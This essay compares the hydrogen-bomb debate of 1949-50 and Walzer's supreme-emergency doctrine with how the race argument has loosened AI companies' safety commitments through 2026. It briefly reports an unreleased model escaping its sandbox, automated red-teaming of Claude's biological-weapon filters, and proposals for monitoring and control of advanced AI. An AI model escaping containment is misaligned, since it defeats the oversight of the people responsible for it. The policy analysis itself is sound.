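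Galison and Bernstein criticise both groups for explaining themselves badly. Fermi and Rabi thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, yet implied, without saying why, that America would need the Super if the Soviets built one. The committee did not explain why it now opposed the Super after supporting slow work on it since 1947. Oppenheimer had written only nine days earlier that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. According to Alvarez, Oppenheimer said over lunch during the meeting that the Soviets would build the Super if America did and would not if America held back, which was far more optimistic than anything in the report. When a lawyer questioned him in 1954, in an exchange printed in Time's *National Affairs*, he said that the committee's opposition had not been permanent, but agreed that the majority had written that a super bomb "should never be produced".

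McMahon attacked the moral distinction by asking the president what difference there was between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same. The question is hard for anyone who accepts a large atomic arsenal, as the committee did. Lee DuBridge, one of the six, replied that whatever the country's moral position was, a much more destructive weapon could only make it worse. He also calculated that about thirty atomic bombs could match the Super against any realistic target, so the Super would add less military power than its size suggested.

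The five atomic energy commissioners split three to two against the Super. Lewis Strauss, one of the two in favor, wrote out three questions for a colleague, the physicist Henry Smyth. The first two were whether the Soviets could build it and whether they might try, and Smyth answered yes to both. The third was whether America could then afford not to have it. Smyth wrote "I don't know", and asked whether America could afford the international situation for which it was partly responsible. Strauss thought this an oversimplification, but Smyth had seen that answering yes to the first two questions does not settle the third.

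The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Harry Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the hydrogen bomb. Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he had little doubt about his decision. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, three senior advisers recommended going ahead, at least as far as a test. He reportedly asked only whether the Russians could do it. That day he announced that work on the bomb would continue, and in March, according to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort. In a poll around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent of Americans supported building the bomb, but about half would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviets first.

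### What the Soviets were doing

Truman's advisers were right about Soviet intentions. Soviet physicists had been studying a hydrogen bomb since 1946. In June 1948, soon after receiving material on the American work from the spy Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet government ordered a more serious effort, and before the end of that year a group that included Andrei Sakharov was working on its own design. Less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, Stalin's government ordered its physicists to build the weapon. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead regardless. Oppenheimer's lunchtime prediction was therefore almost certainly wrong. But the two programmes were never independent, because Fuchs's reports on early American research on the Super had helped to start the Soviet one.

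Whether waiting would have been dangerous is a separate question. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of America's two weapons laboratories, tried to answer it in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975). He assumed that America followed the committee's advice to hold off and the Soviets went ahead anyway. In his most probable alternative history, the Soviets took longer than they really did to reach a much better design, because no American test showed them that one existed. In his worst plausible one, they kept to their actual schedule. In both, a large Soviet test of a less advanced bomb in August 1953 alarmed the United States into starting a crash programme.

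| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the Soviets would have led by only a few months. Turning a first test into an arsenal takes much longer than that, and the United States already had many atomic bombs, including a design with a yield of 500 kilotons. York concludes that the committee's advice was safe. He thinks restraint had much less than an even chance of preventing the hydrogen bomb altogether, but that the benefit would have been worth a small risk.

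York wrote before historians could read Soviet records, and Soviet weapons scientists have since denied that they learned their design from American fallout. If they are right, his worst case becomes more likely, but that case was never very bad. He says less about politics. A Soviet monopoly of even six months might have frightened America's allies, and the Joint Chiefs cared about that as much as the military balance.

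Historians disagree about whether Truman could have chosen otherwise. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, thought Truman missed a real chance to propose a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Galison and Bernstein think the decision was "virtually inevitable", given Truman's own views and the pressure from Congress. Both views may be right, since the proposal could have been worth trying even if Truman was very unlikely to make it. The record best supports Fermi and Rabi's position. Their offer would probably have failed, but the United States would have lost little by making it and could have shown that it had asked.

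### An emergency with no end date

By the mid-1950s each side could destroy the other's cities, and each relied on threatening to do so. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer writes that supreme emergency "has become a permanent condition". A country with nuclear enemies may face blackmail or destruction at any time, and he sees no practical way to prevent this except by threatening to retaliate.

The theologian Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the front bumpers of cars. People would drive very carefully, but it would be wrong even if no baby came to harm. Michael Walzer replies that the civilians whom deterrence holds hostage are not tied to anything and can live ordinary lives, which explains why people put up with deterrence. But he agrees that it is wrong to threaten to kill millions of civilians, and thinks that only necessity can defend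 the threat, for the time being.

This is hard to reconcile with Walzer's requirement that the danger be imminent. Nuclear danger is imminent in the sense that missiles can arrive within half an hour on any day, but not in the sense that there is no time to negotiate, since governments have had decades. Walzer might answer that giving up the threat alone would be dangerous every day, much as Glover warned about unilateral disarmament. That may justify keeping the weapons today, but it does not excuse a government from trying to change the situation. Walzer says that countries must look for ways out and even take risks to find them.

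In a 1996 advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice found that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war. But it could not decide whether this would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president cast the deciding vote. Three of the seven dissenters thought the Court should have declared nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. Another, Rosalyn Higgins, objected that a court should not declare itself unable to answer the central question.

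The Court left room for something like Walzer's exception, but on looser terms, because a state can cease to exist while its people survive. This happened to the Soviet Union and East Germany in the early 1990s. Under the Court's wording, either might have claimed that its survival was at stake if it had been under attack. Neither case would have met Primoratz's standard of "moral disaster".

In 1940 people could at least argue about when the danger had passed, and Churchill's words allowed Walzer to suggest a date. The nuclear emergency has no such date, and its end depends on the rival's consent. Truman promised in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) that the work would continue only until a satisfactory plan existed for international control of atomic energy. Each side could then blame the other for the lack of a plan and keep building.

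The Court did try to set a limit by holding unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude those negotiations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested its first hydrogen bombs, brought cases accusing the nuclear powers of ignoring that duty. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, and in 2016 the Court dismissed all three for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether any of those countries had met the duty.

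## How has the race argument been used against AI safety commitments?

Several AI developers have published safety commitments, which are promises to meet stated safeguards before training or releasing a model, or to stop. The race argument often appears as a reason to relax them. When Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, the United States had never promised not to. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, issued nine versions of its commitments between September 2023 and July 2026. At first it would loosen them only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. By 2026 it could set aside a promise to wait if a competitor had weak safeguards.

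### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September to address catastrophes that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it had to have experts try and fail to get dangerous help from the model.

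Anthropic said it would pause if its models improved faster than its safeguards. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it set its tests to give a warning while a model was still somewhat below the dangerous level. If a model passed that level anyway, staff would lock down the weights and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

In 2023 Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do without it, so it might lower its safeguards if, say, defences against biological attack improved. But a footnote excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. If a rival's chatbot was already helping amateurs to make a pathogen, Anthropic would still have to prevent Claude from helping them, even though Claude might add little to the danger. The company said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It thus rejected, for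 its own conduct, the argument of Glover's weapons scientist that somebody else would do the harm anyway.

The policy did allow for an emergency. Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening" of its limits if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and AI would help to stop it. The company would loosen the limits only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

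This is close to Walzer's supreme emergency. The danger must be grave, probable and imminent, and loosening the limits must help avert it. Anthropic left out the necessity condition, that nothing milder would work. Its board could also loosen the limits more easily, by amending any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises the company on such changes. Still, anyone who read the whole policy in 2023 had good reason to think that a commercial competitor with weak safeguards would not count as an emergency.

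### From an emergency to a small share of the risk

The second version treated rivals differently. Under a footnote to the amendment rules in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. The stated reason is that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk one developer adds beyond what other developers' systems already pose.

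Both versions mention a reckless rival and something imminent, but the justification changed. In 2023 Anthropic would have loosened its limits to stop a catastrophe, whereas in 2025 it might loosen them because the world was already in danger and its own models would add little to that danger. The 2025 version no longer required the rival to be a clearly bad actor, or anyone to show that AI would help defend against it. The imminent event was now the rival's model reaching a certain level of capability, which might happen long before anyone was harmed.

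Anthropic did attach two duties. It would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and would invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. Walzer's politician with dirty hands must admit that he has done wrong, whereas Anthropic would have to admit only that AI had become dangerous and that its own models were part of the danger.

Marginal risks can add up. Suppose one careless company creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and four others then relax their safeguards and each add one percentage point. Each of the four can truthfully call its own share small, but together they have raised the risk from 10 to 14 per cent. In a similar example from Jonathan Glover, 100 bandits steal the lunches of 100 villagers by each taking one bean from every bowl, so no single bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager.

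Despite the footnote, Anthropic would still pause training if the model needed level 3 security before that security was ready. If it could not protect a finished model even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights.

It also weakened some commitments for reasons unrelated to rivals. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before it had built models at the level below, because dangerous abilities did not emerge in distinct levels. In May it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, arguing that theft by the few employees capable of it would not change the risk much. It began applying level 3 safeguards to some models the same month.

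### Dropping the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which the result depends on what every developer does and no single company can secure it. The old policy had required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, but the company argued that society should care about the total risk. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, it argued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

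Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it thought it likely enough to prepare for. It used the same words again in July. Unlike leaders who appeal to a supreme emergency, Anthropic did not claim to be in one. It removed the limit in advance, in case keeping it later did more harm than good.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For dangers that already exist, the two are close. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its level 3 protections against amateurs who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it expects to meet its recommendation for the industry.

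Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own promises are much further apart for AI that could do the work of a large team of top researchers, which might quickly bring on every other danger as well. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports. It adds that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of such advanced AI.

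Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons in a post on the same day. One was that its tests no longer gave clear results. Claude passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, which meant the company could not argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic also complained that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

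These difficulties are real, but they don't explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. Under version 2.2, if the company could not show that a model was below a dangerous level, it had to treat the model as dangerous, and it had done so. If it could not build a safeguard, it had to stop. Only the race argument makes the company's inability to achieve safety by itself a reason to continue, because the argument's premise is that stopping alone would leave the world no safer.

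Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for that decision, because a quietly weakened definition would have been much harder for critics to notice than an announced change.

### When would Anthropic still wait?

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists what the company promises in relation to its competitors. These commitments are the same in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

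| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
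| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.4, this means that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed, or is about to, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Tools that greatly speed up research do not count if overall progress stays steady or slows.

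Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals, one with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones, all have highly capable models. Anthropic has no clear lead and cannot say that *every* competitor is careful, so it has made no promise to wait in this situation. The same is true if the second rival is so secretive that nobody knows how good its safeguards are. Companies in a close race will often be in this situation, and the 2023 promise would have covered it.

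The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2023 Anthropic needed evidence of an emergency before it could loosen its limits. Now it has to wait only if it has the required evidence about its competitors, so it may go ahead when that evidence is unclear.

Anthropic softened this a little in version 3.1, in April. It added to the appendix that it may also pause in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It would be very hard to show that the company had not strongly considered a pause. Anthropic called the revision mostly a clarification.

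The procedure for using marginal risk is much better. Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its share of that risk is small. It must publish a risk report that compares its models and safeguards with its competitors', explains how the comparison affected its decision, and sets out the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive needs the explicit agreement of the board and the Trust to approve the report. Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review.

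Oren Gross wanted officials who break the law in an emergency to admit it and let the public judge them, and these rules have some of the same merit. A company that follows them cannot use the race argument secretly. But no public authority has to agree, and Anthropic may redact the published report. In version 3.4, Anthropic also reduced the number of employees who must see the full text, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It said that it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

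### Did Anthropic break its word?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accuses Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* of breaking promises that many people had relied on when they made important decisions. He thinks the new policy is built around flexibility. His complaint about reliance is plausible, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that many of its recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. For example, a researcher who turned down another job in 2023 because Anthropic had promised to stop if necessary could not get that job back in 2026.

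An Anthropic employee had defended the change in a personal capacity on the day it came out, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself so that it could not change course later.

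The earlier texts only partly support this defence. The board could amend the policy from the start, and by 2025 the footnote about rivals gave a clear warning. But the 2023 version referred to a clearly bad actor and an imminent catastrophe, and it expressly ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for Anthropic's own. In February 2026, Anthropic did not claim that any rival had met the later footnote's conditions. It named no company that had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and it reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

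GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, offers a better defence. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI values the new reports and published goals, though these still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them.

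GovAI is right that an empty promise is worse than none, because other people plan around it. But whether this promise was empty depended largely on Anthropic. Giving notice that a promise will not be kept is more honest than simply breaking it, but the people it was made to still lose what they were promised.

The published goals have produced some results, even though they aren't binding. One goal was to get better at finding ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with outside hackers it had offered rewards. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success, and nothing obliged it to stop training if it failed.

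### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted its own exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It set four conditions:

1. It would rigorously confirm that the risk had really changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
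3. It would satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This is stricter than Anthropic's footnote in the same period. Anthropic could act when a rival was only about to reach a threshold, and it set no limit on how far it could lower its own safeguards.

But the fourth condition guarantees little. If a rival released a model with no filter against questions about nerve agents, a filter that stopped one such question in ten would be more protective. The third condition ought to rule this out, since a model that answers nine in ten of those questions may add a good deal to the risk. But that condition would be less reliable if several companies had already relaxed their safeguards, because each new addition would look smaller beside the existing risk. OpenAI also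 judged for itself whether it had met the condition.

OpenAI's clause kept a general rule and described when the company might depart from it, as Walzer's doctrine does with the ban on killing civilians. Anthropic's version 3.0 has no general promise to pause, so it needs no such exception.

### "As if we were at war"

The American military also uses the race argument, but it is worried about other countries rather than the rival companies that AI companies usually cite. In a memorandum on military AI issued on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the War Department), ranked the risks of moving too slowly above the risks of "imperfect alignment".

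He didn't define "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend, so imperfect alignment could describe an office assistant that sometimes invents a reference or a targeting system that sometimes picks out the wrong people. An army might reasonably accept the first to move faster, but that doesn't justify accepting the second.

Hegseth also told officials to make decisions about risk "as if we were at war", and he created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute, including the department's own rules. The supreme-emergency argument requires someone to show that there is an emergency. Officials who follow Hegseth's instruction can skip that step, much as people who discuss the ticking-bomb case start by assuming that there is a bomb.

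The memorandum also called for contracts that let the military use AI for any lawful purpose. This brought the department into conflict with Anthropic, which prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. These limits applied to customers, unlike the company's promises about training and release, but they raised the same question of whether to keep a limit when others will not observe it.

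In February Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to drop both limits. The department argued that the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. Amodei refused, saying that current AI was not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement and that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

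Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge.

The department's position did not depend on a race, since a government in no hurry could also object to a supplier's conditions. But officials who already believe that delay is the greater danger have less patience for negotiating over limits, and the department gave Anthropic only days.

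OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day the deadline expired, and said that the agreement contained similar protections. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep advanced AI out of the military, as the company could have predicted. Yet Anthropic kept these limits in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause, fearing that competitors would not pause too. The two decisions are consistent, since Anthropic may have thought that taking part in mass surveillance was wrong in itself but that training a model was not. Still, its refusal shows that a company can accept the race argument for one decision without letting it settle another.

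### Slowing down at a cost

In the second half of 2026 some developers began to slow down. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and also paused their evaluation.

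OpenAI defended the September pause in an essay on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Anthropic had described a similar predicament in February as a reason not to promise a pause. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising the disadvantage, and the report gives no figure for it. But the company did pause without waiting for proof that its rivals would do the same.

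Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, signed the essay together with the company. It calls for shared limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of steps, with safeguards required before each one. The limits could rise as developers became more confident in their safety methods. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding.

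OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models and says it will publish its own results over time, though they are commercially sensitive. For a shared limit to work, companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text, and someone would have to check their figures.

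OpenAI uses the danger from competitors as an argument for common rules. If every developer had to meet the same standard, a careful one would not fall behind by meeting it. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather do without superintelligence altogether than let people lose control of the future, and they ask every frontier developer to promise the same. This promise is firmer than the April 2025 clause because it doesn't depend on what a rival has released, but it is less precise because people may disagree about when they have lost control. In the same essay, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

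On the same day, Amodei published his own proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a general way of pacing the most advanced AI, and speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. In September he had called for outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, for democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for cooperation with China on safety alongside continued export controls.

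The race argument no longer leads him to oppose slowing down, but it is still one of his reasons for rejecting a complete stop. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that careful developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that careful developers could not do so.

Anthropic is also slowing down a little on its own. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it has paused the general release of new advanced models and moved pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next one from November to January. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computers that better protect its model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model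 to help research future ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and he called the company's delays costly. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before his essay, and investors had valued it at up to two trillion dollars on the first day.

The six-week delay is short and has a planned end, unlike the pause that Anthropic promised in 2023, which would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. This delay is good evidence that a leading company can wait a modest time while its competitors continue, but it doesn't show that a company could withstand stopping for a year.

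Amodei defends his company's approach as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic draws other developers into a race for more powerful AI as well as better safeguards, and he considers even Anthropic's safeguards woefully inadequate.

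He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can lead a Race to the Top from second place, although less effectively. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise partly because a developer that paused alone might lose its influence on safety. If a company in second place still has a good deal of influence, a pause would do less harm than Anthropic feared.

None of these delays restores the promise to pause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set a date for publishing a policy framework on the pace of development. Amodei describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that he hopes to formalise over time.

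## Does the AI race meet the tests of an emergency?

The race argument passes the test of gravity, since a dictatorship that used AI to gain lasting control of the world would be among the worst possible outcomes. It is much weaker on the other five tests. There is little evidence that dropping safeguards would keep a careful country or company ahead for long, and if AI will be powerful enough to make losing the race so frightening, racing to build it is also very dangerous. Some people who expect AI to become this powerful consider using force to stop its development instead, but their argument has many of the same weaknesses.

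### The case for racing

Supporters of racing are mostly thinking of AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence would be far better still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for racing to four assumptions:

1. Somebody can build AGI soon.
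2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not will have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Another country is racing to build AGI, or probably will.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said that democracies need to develop it before authoritarian states do, though Amodei now also wants to slow the pace. The fear is that an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage could abolish free elections everywhere and watch people so closely that nobody could ever overthrow it. That danger comes close to what Walzer meant by a supreme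 emergency, because it threatens the freedom of every political community.

AI companies add the argument about influence that Anthropic used when it dropped its promise to pause. A careful developer that falls behind also loses access to the most capable systems, which are the most useful for safety researchers to study and may soon do some of the research.

These two arguments support different conclusions. No dictatorship gains when one American company overtakes another, so a company cannot justify cutting corners to beat an American competitor by citing the danger from China. It has to show that the competitor would be much more careless, or that its own caution would help a Chinese developer catch up with both of them.

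### How likely is a decisive advantage, and how soon?

The second assumption is the most doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an AI's owner might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, for example at level 30 when everyone else is at level 15, whereas supporters of racing often imagine a level at which a one-step lead would be enough. Armies would still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture. A rival could also steal the model. On a five-level scale of computer security, where the fifth level would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state, people generally put AI companies at level two or three.

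The best reply is that AI may start to improve itself. If each generation of models quickly builds a better one, a lead of a few months could become enormous before anyone caught up. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think this self-improvement may already be in its early stages, because AI systems now do so much of the programming at AI companies. So a decisive advantage is possible, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every measure a nuclear power might take to protect its weapons.

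It is also unclear whether China is racing. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose study Rendall and colleagues cite, concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that it is. The American government has not always acted as if it believed the story, since it has let Nvidia sell some very capable chips to China. On the other hand, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies. That is competitive, but a government can want a strong AI industry without trying to build a superintelligence first. China could also be running a secret project, and nobody can search its laboratories the way the Alsos mission could search German ones for a bomb programme in 1944.

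The argument does not clearly pass the test of imminence. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts put the chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. Estimates have since become much shorter, and many people now expect AGI within ten years, but even that is long enough to negotiate. A supporter of racing can answer that data centres and chip factories take years to build, so a country could lose the race long before anyone built AGI. On that view, the action is urgent even though the danger is not imminent, which is how the Israeli Supreme Court treated Firas Tbeish's knowledge of hidden weapons. But an emergency defined this way could last as long as the rivalry.

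### Would looser safeguards buy a lead?

The latest figures that Abiri gives for the gap between American and Chinese models come from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by only 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap also narrowed on two standard tests:

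| Measure | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 9.3 per cent (January 2024) | 1.7 per cent (February 2025) |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

This happened although the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI as China, and nearly twelve times as much private investment in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best for a reported $6 million, though that covers only the final training run, and developing the model probably cost much more. The figures for the gap are limited because a test can't separate models that all score close to full marks. Several generations of models have also appeared since February 2025, so the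 gap may have widened again.

A small gap between rivals supports both sides of the argument. It makes the fear of falling behind more reasonable, because a country that leads by a few months could lose its lead by pausing for a year. But if rivals can catch up this fast, a country that drops its safeguards to gain three months will probably lose that advantage. A careful country that fell behind could also catch up by studying its rival's published research and building on its open models, as Chinese companies have done with American ones.

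Abiri's article argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should remove rules on AI to win the race. He says this makes sense only if a lead lasts, the rules slow developers down enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty development takes away. He rejects all three claims. On the second, he argues that good rules often help innovation because companies then know what to expect. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, and one review in that field found generally small effects on competitiveness. That research is a poor guide to the effects of a rule that stops a company from training its next model. OpenAI says its own pause in September was costly, and a long pause probably would be too.

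The answer surely depends on which safeguard would be skipped. Two weeks of testing is a short delay, whereas waiting until nobody can steal the model might take years. But security also protects a developer's lead. If a developer neglects it to save time, a rival may steal the model and benefit from the faster work without having done it.

Abiri thinks deregulation would make countries less secure even if it sped up research. Without checks on models and on orders for synthetic DNA, small groups could get help making biological weapons that once required a state laboratory. This is a good argument against removing every rule, but few supporters of racing want that. A government could let companies train larger models while still requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers.

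### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

The race argument says that holding back would be foolish whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum test this with a series of simple games between two countries. Each country either races or holds back, and the numbers show how good the result is for one of them. They begin with the view of people who favour racing and then change one number at a time:

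| Result for country A | The case for racing | More risk if both race | Less to gain from winning | Cooperation possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and each get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced.

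The next change makes a race between the two countries more dangerous, which lowers the result for both from 2 to 1, but each still does better by racing. The third version lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning might not bring a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still never does worse than holding back and does better if B races, so a nervous government would probably still race.

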